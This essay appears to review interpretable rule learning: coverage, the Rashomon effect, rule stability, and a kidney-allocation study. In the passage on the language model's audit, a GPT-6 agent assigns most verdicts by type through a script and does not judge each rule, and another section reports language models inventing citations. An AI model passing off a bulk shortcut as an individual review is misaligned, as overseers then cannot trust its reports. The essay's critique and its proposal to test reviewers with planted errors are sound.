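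In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) found much lower coverage when they ran several rule learners on 12 data sets. Lakkaraju's program covered 35% of cases on average, and RIPPER, another well-known rule learner, covered 31%. Yet both were right on 80% or more of all cases, counting those the default decided. They call this the "high accuracy-low coverage problem".

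One of their data sets, which records a bank's marketing calls, shows how this can happen. Lakkaraju's program covered 10% of customers and was right about 89% of all customers. But about 89% of customers turned the offer down, so a model with no rules could have done equally well by always predicting "no".

Antony and colleagues therefore made coverage the goal and turned the other qualities into limits. Their program discards candidate rules that are too long or not accurate enough, then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and removes any remaining candidate that overlaps with it too much. It stops at a maximum number of rules, which they varied between 3 and 12. These are the averages across the 12 data sets:

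| Program | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antony and colleagues | 7 | 97% | 85% |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 8 | 35% | 82% |
| RIPPER | 7 | 31% | 80% |

A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is far too large to read, also averaged about 85%. So on these data, a small rule set could cover nearly everyone with almost no loss of accuracy.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the older program, because Antony and colleagues chose its seven weights from a range of 1 to 500 and do not mention the 15% limit on uncovered cases that its inventors used. To reach high coverage, Antony and colleagues' own program may accept a rule that is right only 60% of the time, and two rules that share a large part of their cases, depending on its settings. Their results tables give accuracy, coverage and size but not overlap, so a reader can't tell how often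 a tie-break decides between overlapping rules.

### How far short rule sets fall behind

Soegeng and colleagues, whose company sells their method, compared their rules with TabM, a neural network for tabular data that has no limit on its complexity. Complexity is again the number of conditions plus one, and the scores are on the same scale as before:

| Data set | What the model predicts | Complexity of the rules | Score of the rules | Score of TabM |
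|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 9 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Heart | Whether a patient has heart disease | 11 | 0.931 | 0.924 |
| Credit cards | Whether a customer will default | 128 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| Income | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 152 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| Electricity | Whether the price will rise | 99 | 0.882 | 0.967 |
| Jungle | Who wins a board-game endgame | 262 | 0.892 | 0.997 |
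| Covertype | The type of forest on a plot of land | 194 | 0.855 | 0.980 |

Nine units of complexity are enough for the rules to match the neural network almost exactly on COMPAS, but 194 units still leave a large gap on covertype. If we pick one covertype plot of each type at random, the rules rank the pair wrongly 14.5% of the time, about seven times as often as TabM (2%).

Small differences in the table mean little. On another set of loan records, the rules scored 0.792 and TabM scored 0.733, but the standard errors were 0.04 and 0.03, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

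More rules do not always close a gap. On covertype, an older method called RuleFit scored 0.847 with a complexity of only 39, so a model with five times the complexity gained less than 0.01. On records of road accidents, however, size made a real difference:

| Model for the road accident data | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear rule model | 24 | 0.760 |
| Rules of Soegeng and colleagues | 236 | 0.776 |
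| Classy, a rule-list program | 1,348 | 0.844 |
| TabM | No limit | 0.885 |

The three rule methods differ in more than size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding conditions. But choosing a short model here would probably mean losing at least 0.07.

Rules can fall even further behind when the model has to predict a quantity. On bicycle hire records, Soegeng's rules, with a complexity of 299, accounted for 70% of the variation in demand, while TabM accounted for 95%. Each rule adds a fixed amount to the prediction whenever it applies, so a rule set needs many small steps to approximate a smooth curve.

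Some of the loss comes from limits on the kinds of conditions a rule can use. In *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026) let a condition combine several features in a weighted sum. Their method needed one rule with three conditions to recognise one species of iris at a given level of accuracy, while a model with ordinary conditions needed four rules with eight conditions. Across 14 tasks, their models were simpler than those of competing methods and about as accurate or more accurate.

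However, one of the three iris conditions is that 0.86 times the petal length, minus the sepal width, is at least −0.5, and few people have a name for that quantity. The same method can produce conditions that are easier to recognise, such as one that amounts to a limit on body-mass index, which a doctor would read as a single idea. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of complexity reflects the memory needed to store a model more than the mental effort of using it.

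### The argument that simplicity is often free

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complicated models. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this is usually false for tables of data with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if two cases with identical features can turn out differently, as when only one of two apparently identical borrowers repays.

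Her argument uses an observation of Breiman's own. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models whose error on the training data is at most

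error of the best model + θ,

where θ is the extra error that the builder will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is 1 percentage point, every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time belongs to the set. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Start with a large class of complicated models, which includes a smaller class of simple ones.
2. Suppose the Rashomon set of the large class is big enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models.
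3. Suppose every good complicated model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same predictions.
4. Suppose a small change in predictions causes only a small change in error.
5. Then the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model, and a larger set contains more of them.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate why the number of good models matters with an example of 100,000 models, of which 1% are about as good as the best. If the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% probability that the best of them performs nearly as well as the best of all. If only 0.1% of the 100,000 are good, 5,156 simple models are needed.

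They concede that nobody would choose simple models at random. Short rule sets may all be clustered far from the good models in the larger class, and then the third step fails. The bank's odd-number policy is an extreme case. Any rule that leaves out one or more of the ten signs matches as many applicants with an odd number of signs as with an even number, so it is right exactly half the time. A model limited to a handful of rules would do barely better than tossing a coin, although a full table would be perfect.

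Semenova and colleagues also say that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice. The argument gives builders a good reason to look for a simple model, but no guarantee of finding one. Rudin's earlier *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says only that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models.

### Why noise helps simple models

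*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the Rashomon set, the set of models about as good as the best one, is often large. Noise makes outcomes vary more, so a complicated model that fits past data closely does worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class falls in the Rashomon set.

The bank's table of 1,024 types of applicant illustrates the first step. Suppose applicants of every type have a 60% chance of repaying, and the bank fills in each row from the records of three past applicants. Approving everyone would be right 60% of the time. But in about 35% of the rows, at least two of the three past applicants failed to repay, so the bank refuses the next applicant of that type. The table is therefore right about only 53% of new applicants. Approving everyone, the simplest possible model, is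 more accurate because it bases a single decision on all 3,072 records.

If the ten features determined the outcome with certainty, one record per row would make the table perfect, and merging rows with different answers would only cause mistakes. The advantage of a simple model also shrinks with more data. With 300 noisy records in each row, the table would almost never give the wrong answer, and it could include real differences between types of applicant that a short rule set must leave out.

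Rudin's experience fits this account. Starting in 2007, she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the 1880s. None of the more complicated methods did better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could also comment on the simpler models, and their comments helped the team fix problems in the data.

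Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had reported something similar in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds the example of a competition whose organisers did not believe an interpretable model could be accurate on their data.

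Part of the dispute is about what "simple" means. Rudin thinks Breiman meant linear models and the decision trees that his program, CART, could build on the computers of 1984. CART adds one question at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper, which includes well-optimised trees, points scores, and models that add up a curve for each feature. Hoadley's scorecard, with 27 or more characteristics, would exceed many limits on the number of rules. Her evidence therefore strongly supports readable models in general, but gives weaker support for a limit of, say, ten if-then rules.

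Better search does not always make short trees competitive, either. Soegeng and colleagues included GOSDT, a program Rudin helped develop that finds optimal small trees. On COMPAS it scored 0.677 with a complexity of 13, while their own rules scored 0.730 with a complexity of 9. The comparison probably understates GOSDT's quality, because GOSDT is designed to minimise wrong decisions and this score measures how well a model ranks people.

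Searching for a good short model also takes longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". A few more hours of computing would matter little to a bank that trains a model once a year.

### Which data favour a short model

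Rudin does not claim that simple models perform as well as complex ones on every problem. She contrasts noisy problems with ones such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer never changes for a given image and very complicated networks perform best. Soegeng and colleagues' results broadly fit this distinction. Rules came close to TabM in predicting reoffending, heart disease and credit card default, which depend on many things that nobody recorded. They fell far behind on the board game, where the position largely determines who wins if both sides play well, and on forest type, which depends a lot on terrain and soil.

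The electricity data fit less well, because the rules scored 0.085 less than TabM even though prices are noisy. A partly random problem can still have complicated patterns that a large model can learn, especially if there are many records. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* also measured a loss on noisy medical data, where readable rules raised the average cost of decisions about donated kidneys by 9.1%.

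*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy test, which can be done before searching for a short model. The test is to run several very different methods, such as logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and an accurate simple model is more likely to exist. On the bail records of Lakkaraju and colleagues, eight methods scored between 0.664 and 0.712, which suggests that a short model would score nearly as well. The test isn't conclusive, because similar scores could also mean that all the methods missed the same pattern.

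*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), a newer comparison of methods on 30 data sets, suggests that this is common. The larger version of the paper's own rule learner had the highest average accuracy of all the trees and rule sets, at 83.2%, but was statistically indistinguishable from logistic regression. Another rule learner produced particularly complex models and averaged only 77.9%, so extra size alone does not ensure higher accuracy.

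A builder can also measure directly how much accuracy a size limit loses by training models of increasing size. Semenova and colleagues did this on 52 data sets, using increasingly deep decision trees or increasingly complicated formulas. Every time, the training error of the best model fell and then levelled off, while the share of models that were about as good eventually shrank. They suggest stopping at the bend, where further complexity no longer reduces the error much. That size suits the data, but a person may not be able to audit a model that large. On the road accident records, the bend might come after a thousand conditions.

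### Equally accurate models with different rules

Rudin pointed out in 2018 that a large Rashomon set also has a drawback. If many different models are about equally good, a small change in the data can make the program choose a completely different one. A hospital that retrains its model every year might then have to audit new rules each time, even though the accuracy has hardly changed.

Liu and Mazumder demonstrate this with a data set about galaxies. They trained three programs on five different selections of the data, and each program produced nine rules every time. RuleFit considers only accuracy, while SIRUS keeps the rules that turn up most often when it trains on many resampled versions of the data. MOSS, their own program, considers both. The last column shows the share of the variation in new data that the rules accounted for, on average:

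| Program | Rules that appeared all five times | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0 of 9 | 85% |
| SIRUS | 2 of 9 | 74% |
| MOSS | 4 of 9 | 83% |

MOSS first calculates how often each candidate rule appears in the resampled data. It then looks for the set of k rules with the lowest error whose frequencies add up to at least a chosen minimum. With nine rules and a minimum of 4.5, for example, the rules must appear at least half the time on average. Raising the minimum makes the set more stable but usually less accurate, and the builder can compare the results before choosing.

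In this example, MOSS lost two percentage points of accuracy in exchange for four stable rules, which seems worthwhile for an auditor. Liu and Mazumder chose the example to introduce their method, so the tradeoff may be worse on other data. A stable rule also isn't necessarily safe. The asthma rule reflected a real pattern in the hospital records, so it would probably have appeared repeatedly.

A large Rashomon set of good models can help a reviewer who finds a rule like that, because there is a good chance that the set contains a nearly as accurate model without the rule. Semenova and colleagues make the same point about other requirements, such as fairness or a predicted risk that never falls as a certain feature rises. The reviewer can add the requirement and retrain the model.

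But "nearly as accurate" describes an average over everyone. In the earlier hospital example, 50 of 10,000 patients have a rare lung disease. If θ is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set can include a model that matches the best one on all other patients but is wrong about all 50 of these, because their errors add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. A comparison of overall scores would show almost no loss of accuracy, yet the hospital would send all 50 home. To detect this, the hospital would have to measure errors for that group separately at each model size it considers.

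## What happens when the decision is a matter of life and death?

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Many were probably usable, but a kidney deteriorates while coordinators look for someone to accept it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), Madeleine Pollack and colleagues use readable rules to identify such kidneys early. A wrong rule could deprive a patient of a transplant, so someone has to audit the rules before anyone relies on them. There are 113 rules, more than five times as many as Liu and Mazumder think a person can audit by hand.

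### Which kidneys should skip the queue?

When a kidney becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients, and the regional organisation that recovered the kidney offers it to their hospitals in that order. If the organisation expects this to take too long, it may skip ahead to a hospital that is likely to accept it. This practice, called out-of-sequence placement, may save the kidney, but it passes over patients with higher priority.

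The models estimate the probability, p, that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney. Pollack and colleagues used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and set aside 21,574 of them for the final test. About 65% of the test kidneys were accepted by someone in the first 100 places.

Keeping a kidney in sequence is a mistake if nobody accepts it early, because it may go to waste. The researchers gave this mistake a cost of 1. They gave a cost of 0.5 to the opposite mistake, moving a kidney that would have found an early taker anyway. The expected costs are:

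- keep in sequence: 1 − p
- move out of sequence: 0.5 × p

These are equal when p is 2/3, so keeping the kidney in sequence does less expected harm when p is above 2/3, and moving it does less when p is below. The 0.5 is a value judgment, and an auditor should look at it before reading any of the rules. If skipping patients unfairly counted as much as risking a kidney, the threshold would fall to 1/2, and some rules that now move kidneys would keep them in sequence instead.

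### Acting only when the evidence is clear

Two models make the decisions. One is a decision tree, in which each kidney reaches exactly one end point. Pollack and colleagues merged neighbouring end points that led to the same action, reducing the number of rules from 63 to 35. The other is a set of 80 rules that Liu and Mazumder's program FIRE selected from a random forest. These rules can overlap, and some kidneys match none of them.

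The researchers then checked each rule against 21,573 kidneys that neither model was trained on. They counted how many of the matching kidneys had an early taker and calculated a 99% confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true rate. A model acts only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. These three rules from the tree, slightly shortened, show the possible results. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

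| Kidneys that match the rule | Accepted early | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Middling quality, little scarring, creatinine up to 1.675 | 68% to 76% | keep in sequence |
| The same, but creatinine from 1.675 to 2.595 | 38% to 65% | move out of sequence |
| Good quality, creatinine up to 2.595, more scarring | 49% to 71% | none |

A rule based on few kidneys has a wide interval. If 70 of 100 matching kidneys found an early taker, the interval would run from about 57% to 80%, and the model would not act. With 1,400 of 2,000, it would run from about 67.3% to 72.6%, just above the threshold, and the model would keep the kidney in sequence. But the interval describes the average of a group. Under the rule in the second row, the model moves every matching kidney, even though as many as 65% of them might have found an early taker.

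If a kidney matches several forest rules, the forest model combines their intervals by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. It therefore acts only if every matching rule leads to the same action. Of the 80 forest rules, 78 could lead to an action, which together with the tree's 35 makes 113.

If one of the two models recommends an action and the other recommends the same action or abstains, the system follows the recommendation. If both abstain or they recommend opposite actions, it leaves the decision about the kidney to a person. In the study, XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, stood in for that person, with no limit on its size.

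### What the rules cost

| Who decided | Share of kidneys | Average cost | XGBoost's cost on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule models | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Rules made the decision for 93.5% of the kidneys. The whole system's accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and its average cost was 9.1% higher. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model gave a decision. When the tree decided alone, it was right just 56.5% of the time.

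The builders could also defer those kidneys to people. The extra cost would then fall from 9.1% to 3.1%, but people would have to review 4,453 of the test kidneys instead of 1,393. That estimate assumes people would do as well as XGBoost, which nobody has tested.

When Pollack and colleagues allowed at most eight forest rules, the program kept seven instead of 80, and the two models still decided 89.2% of the kidneys. The other 73 rules added only about four percentage points. The average cost was slightly lower with seven rules, partly because XGBoost decided more of the kidneys. The researchers preferred the larger set because it deferred fewer cases, but they did not count the extra work for an auditor.

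Much of that work is checking whether rules overlap. The tree's rules never overlap with each other, but any two of the 78 forest rules can, which gives 3,003 pairs by n(n − 1)/2. Each forest rule can also overlap with any of the 35 tree rules, which adds 2,730 pairs. At five seconds a pair, comparing all 5,733 would take about eight hours, while reading the 113 rules at thirty seconds each would take less than one. With seven forest rules, there would be at most 266 pairs, which would take about 22 minutes to compare. Software could do most of this work in either case.

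The system also handles conflicts more safely than the bank's tie-break did. The two models chose opposite actions for 350 test kidneys, and the system deferred all of them. But if two forest rules disagree, the forest model abstains and the tree can decide alone, even though one of those rules opposed its choice. In about a third of the decisions the tree made alone, the kidney matched at least one forest rule but the combined interval was inconclusive. A reviewer can't tell from the text of a forest rule when this will happen.

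### What a reviewer has to know

This is one of the tree's rules:

- If the KDPI is at most 43.5%, creatinine is above 3.765 and the donor's cause of death is not recorded as anoxia, move the kidney out of sequence.

The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) runs from 0% to 100%, and lower is better. Anoxia is a lack of oxygen. The rule is short, and anyone with these definitions could apply it. Between 16% and 53% of the kidneys it covers were accepted early, which clearly supports the rule's action. But the language model that audited the rules recommended the opposite action.

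The cited studies examined acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage that can raise creatinine and may heal. Recipients of injured kidneys did not necessarily lose them sooner than other recipients. But the studies followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, and the ones they refused may have been worse.

A reviewer also has to notice that the rule predicts which kidneys surgeons will accept, not how well the kidneys will work. If surgeons go on refusing these kidneys, keeping them in sequence could waste them, even if the surgeons are wrong to refuse. By the study's own formula, at 53.4%, the top of the interval, keeping a kidney in sequence has an expected loss of 0.466, compared with 0.267 for moving it. The reversal makes sense only if surgeons change their behaviour, a condition Pollack and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss a similar rule.

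The condition about anoxia is harder to interpret. The researchers treat the absence of anoxia as a good sign, yet in their data, a similar rule for donors over 39 who did die of anoxia has a higher interval, from 40% to 67%. Perhaps surgeons expect kidney damage from a sudden loss of oxygen to heal. A transplant specialist might know whether that is right, but the rule doesn't include that explanation. The full rule also matches kidneys with no recorded KDPI, a detail missing from the shortened version in the paper's table.

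The reviewer also needs to know the law. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, says in *Staying Compliant* that out-of-sequence placement breaks national policy and that there is no approved exception for faster placement. HRSA's *OPTN Board approves removal of OPTN guidance* reports that in December 2025 a working group had only draft criteria for which kidneys should qualify. So a rule that places kidneys out of sequence could be medically sound but not permitted. HRSA adds that the share of unused kidneys has risen along with out-of-sequence placement. This doesn't prove that the practice fails, since organisations may be skipping patients on the list more often because more kidneys are hard to place.

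Pollack and colleagues also excluded donors with a recorded out-of-sequence placement, so their recent data leave out many kidneys for which organisations abandoned the queue early. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 4,595 out-of-sequence transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of all transplants from dead donors. Among donors with one kidney placed normally and the other out of sequence, organisations first skipped the queue at a median position of 393 in 2020 but 28 in 2024. Neither organ quality nor timing appeared to explain the choice.

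The findings of Yu and colleagues also support having written rules. Each organisation now decides for itself when to skip the queue, and an outsider can't audit a decision that has no stated reason. Even 113 imperfect rules would give critics something specific to object to.

But a rule may not be auditable even if people wrote it and it fits in a sentence. OPTN (2025), the network that runs the American transplant system, gives an example in its summary of an August meeting. A committee wanted to treat a kidney as hard to place if it had at least two of a short list of clinical features, or had spent six hours in cold storage. About a third of the transplants in 2024 would have qualified. Critics objected that the rule was too general, and that nobody could audit it because the records did not reliably show how long a kidney had been cold when an organisation first offered it out of sequence.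 The committee replied that the computer system logs the time of every electronic offer. Its members also discussed offers made by telephone, which the log can miss.

### The language model's audit

Pollack and colleagues want clinicians to audit the rules, but in the study they gave the job to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6. It chose 20 sources, 18 of them research papers, and recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight. All eight reversals would stop the rules from moving kidneys out of sequence. If the agent was right, the rules could still make the decision for 81% of the test kidneys.

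There are good reasons to doubt some of these verdicts. The researchers had told the agent to pay particular attention to rules that move kidneys because of high creatinine, and six of the eight reversals concern such rules. The agent may be right about them, but it did not discover the problem on its own. The other two reversals concern rules that treat all scarring of the kidney's filters above 10% alike. The studies the agent cited cover only kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, while these rules apply to much better kidneys. That seems a reason to ask a physician about the rules rather than reverse them.

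The agent also did not judge every rule separately. It inspected the whole list, then wrote a script that gave individual reasons for the eight reversals and some of the referrals, and assigned most other verdicts by type. It was least critical of rules that keep kidneys in sequence, which generally passed even though they account for most of the accuracy the system loses. The system wrongly keeps 25.2% of hard-to-place kidneys in sequence, compared with 22.3% for XGBoost.

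Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory and say it still needs clinical validation. No physician checked the agent's verdicts, so its error rate is unknown.

### One curator and 436 rules

A person did review every rule in another project. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (Paukstys, 2026) describes rules for a device that monitors people in bed for signs of seizures and breathing trouble. Four commercial language models read the documentation of 68 public data sets and proposed 695 rules. Software removed duplicates and merged similar rules, leaving 436. One curator checked each of these for supporting literature, a sensible threshold and a suitable sensor on the device, among other things.

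| Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|
| Ready to build and test | 94 |
| Needs a feasibility test | 97 |
| Useful only as background for other rules | 81 |
| Needs a clinician | 100 |
| Unsuitable | 64 |

The review found invented citations, thresholds that had drifted from their original values, and rules that the models had labeled as more ready than they were. Before the final merge, an automatic check of 649 rules flagged 51 impossible or suspicious thresholds. Another AI system rechecked 50 of the rules and marked about half as needing a feasibility test or clarification.

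Paukstys also reports that agreement between the four language models did not predict which rules stayed in the library after duplicates were removed. Of the rules that all four models proposed, 93% stayed, compared with 95% of those that only one proposed. Removing duplicates doesn't test whether a rule is true, so these figures don't show whether rules that all four models propose are more likely to be true.

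No second person repeated the review, so nobody can estimate how many wrong rules the curator missed. Outsiders can't check the rules either, because Paukstys, who founded the company that owns them, has not published them. He does not treat the 94 rules as a working detector and says they still need testing on the device.

At the other extreme, some builders leave people out altogether. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules for predicting which company founders will succeed. A program keeps a rule if it matches between 1% and 50% of founders and those founders succeed significantly more often than average. These tests may be acceptable for making a first list of possible investments, but a hospital could not rely on them, because the asthma rule would probably have passed.

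### How often do reviewers make mistakes?

Several recent medical studies had professionals check the work of machines. Most of them measured whether a decision followed from a rule, which is easier than judging the rule:

- In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three people examined 400 cases that a program had edited, with the governing rule in front of them. The new decision was right in 385 cases, or 96%.
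- In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), two clinicians labelled 24 patient records according to given rules and agreed on 22. The paper warns that this supports only the rules in the test.
- In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), clinicians rated reports in which AI models had audited patients' records. They called 73% of the reports in one sample sound and 81% in another. The most common error was misapplying a criterion, ahead of missing evidence.

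Judging the rules themselves takes more people. For *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), panels of specialists agreed on 240 rules for 40 difficult cases. In one round, 14 experts produced 142 case reviews, and in the next, three experts considered each of 116 further questions. The panels found 139 of the final rules acceptable and the other 101 (42%) acceptable only under certain conditions. A reviewer who can only keep or delete a rule could not record that second verdict.

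*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives the most useful error estimate for a machine reviewer. A language model checked medical statements against official guidelines on heart disease and accepted 14,274 of them. Experts examined 100 of the accepted statements without knowing the model's verdicts and found five errors. Adjusted for how the sample was chosen, the estimated share of errors among all accepted statements was 3.2%, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 6.7%.

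The five errors were small deviations rather than inventions, such as a heart rate of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, or a recommendation labelled one grade too strong. Such errors are a serious weakness in a reviewer of rules, since most medical rules contain a threshold. A second language model had rejected three of the five statements and marked another as impossible to verify, so a second machine reviewer may help. However, three of the errors came from a group of 11 statements that the researchers had included because the second model disputed them.

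Some machine reviews of rules ignore thresholds. In *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (2026), the agent that learned a set of rules for correcting scan reports also judged whether those rules were medically plausible. It considered the direction of each comparison but not the number. A reviewer like this could confirm that high creatinine is a bad sign without checking whether 1.675 is the right cutoff.

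### Should a language model audit rules?

The best argument for using a language model to check the rules is the amount of reading. Checking 113 rules against 20 sources takes 2,260 comparisons, and few transplant surgeons have time for that. Even one rule can take an afternoon, as with Clancey's tetracycline example. A language model can search the literature for every rule and repeat the search when new studies appear.

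But somebody then has to audit the reviewer. If the kidney agent were wrong about 3.2% of the rules it approved, about two of the 62 would be bad. That rate comes from an easier task, comparing statements with a written guideline, so the real rate could well be higher. A physician would still have to read all 62 rules to find the bad ones.

The agent saves less work than it seems to on a set of this size. At five minutes a rule, a physician could judge all 113 in about nine and a half hours, which is not much for a system that would affect thousands of kidneys a year. The agent would be more useful if it found the relevant studies and left the verdict to the physician. With 5,000 rules, the same review would take more than 400 hours, and the physician would be much more tempted to accept the agent's verdicts.

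Builders can measure how far to trust such an agent by planting errors. Pollack and colleagues could take ten rules that transplant specialists are sure about, reverse the action in each, and count how many the agent catches. They should include a false rule that keeps very poor kidneys in sequence, because an agent that approves nearly every rule of that type would probably approve it too.
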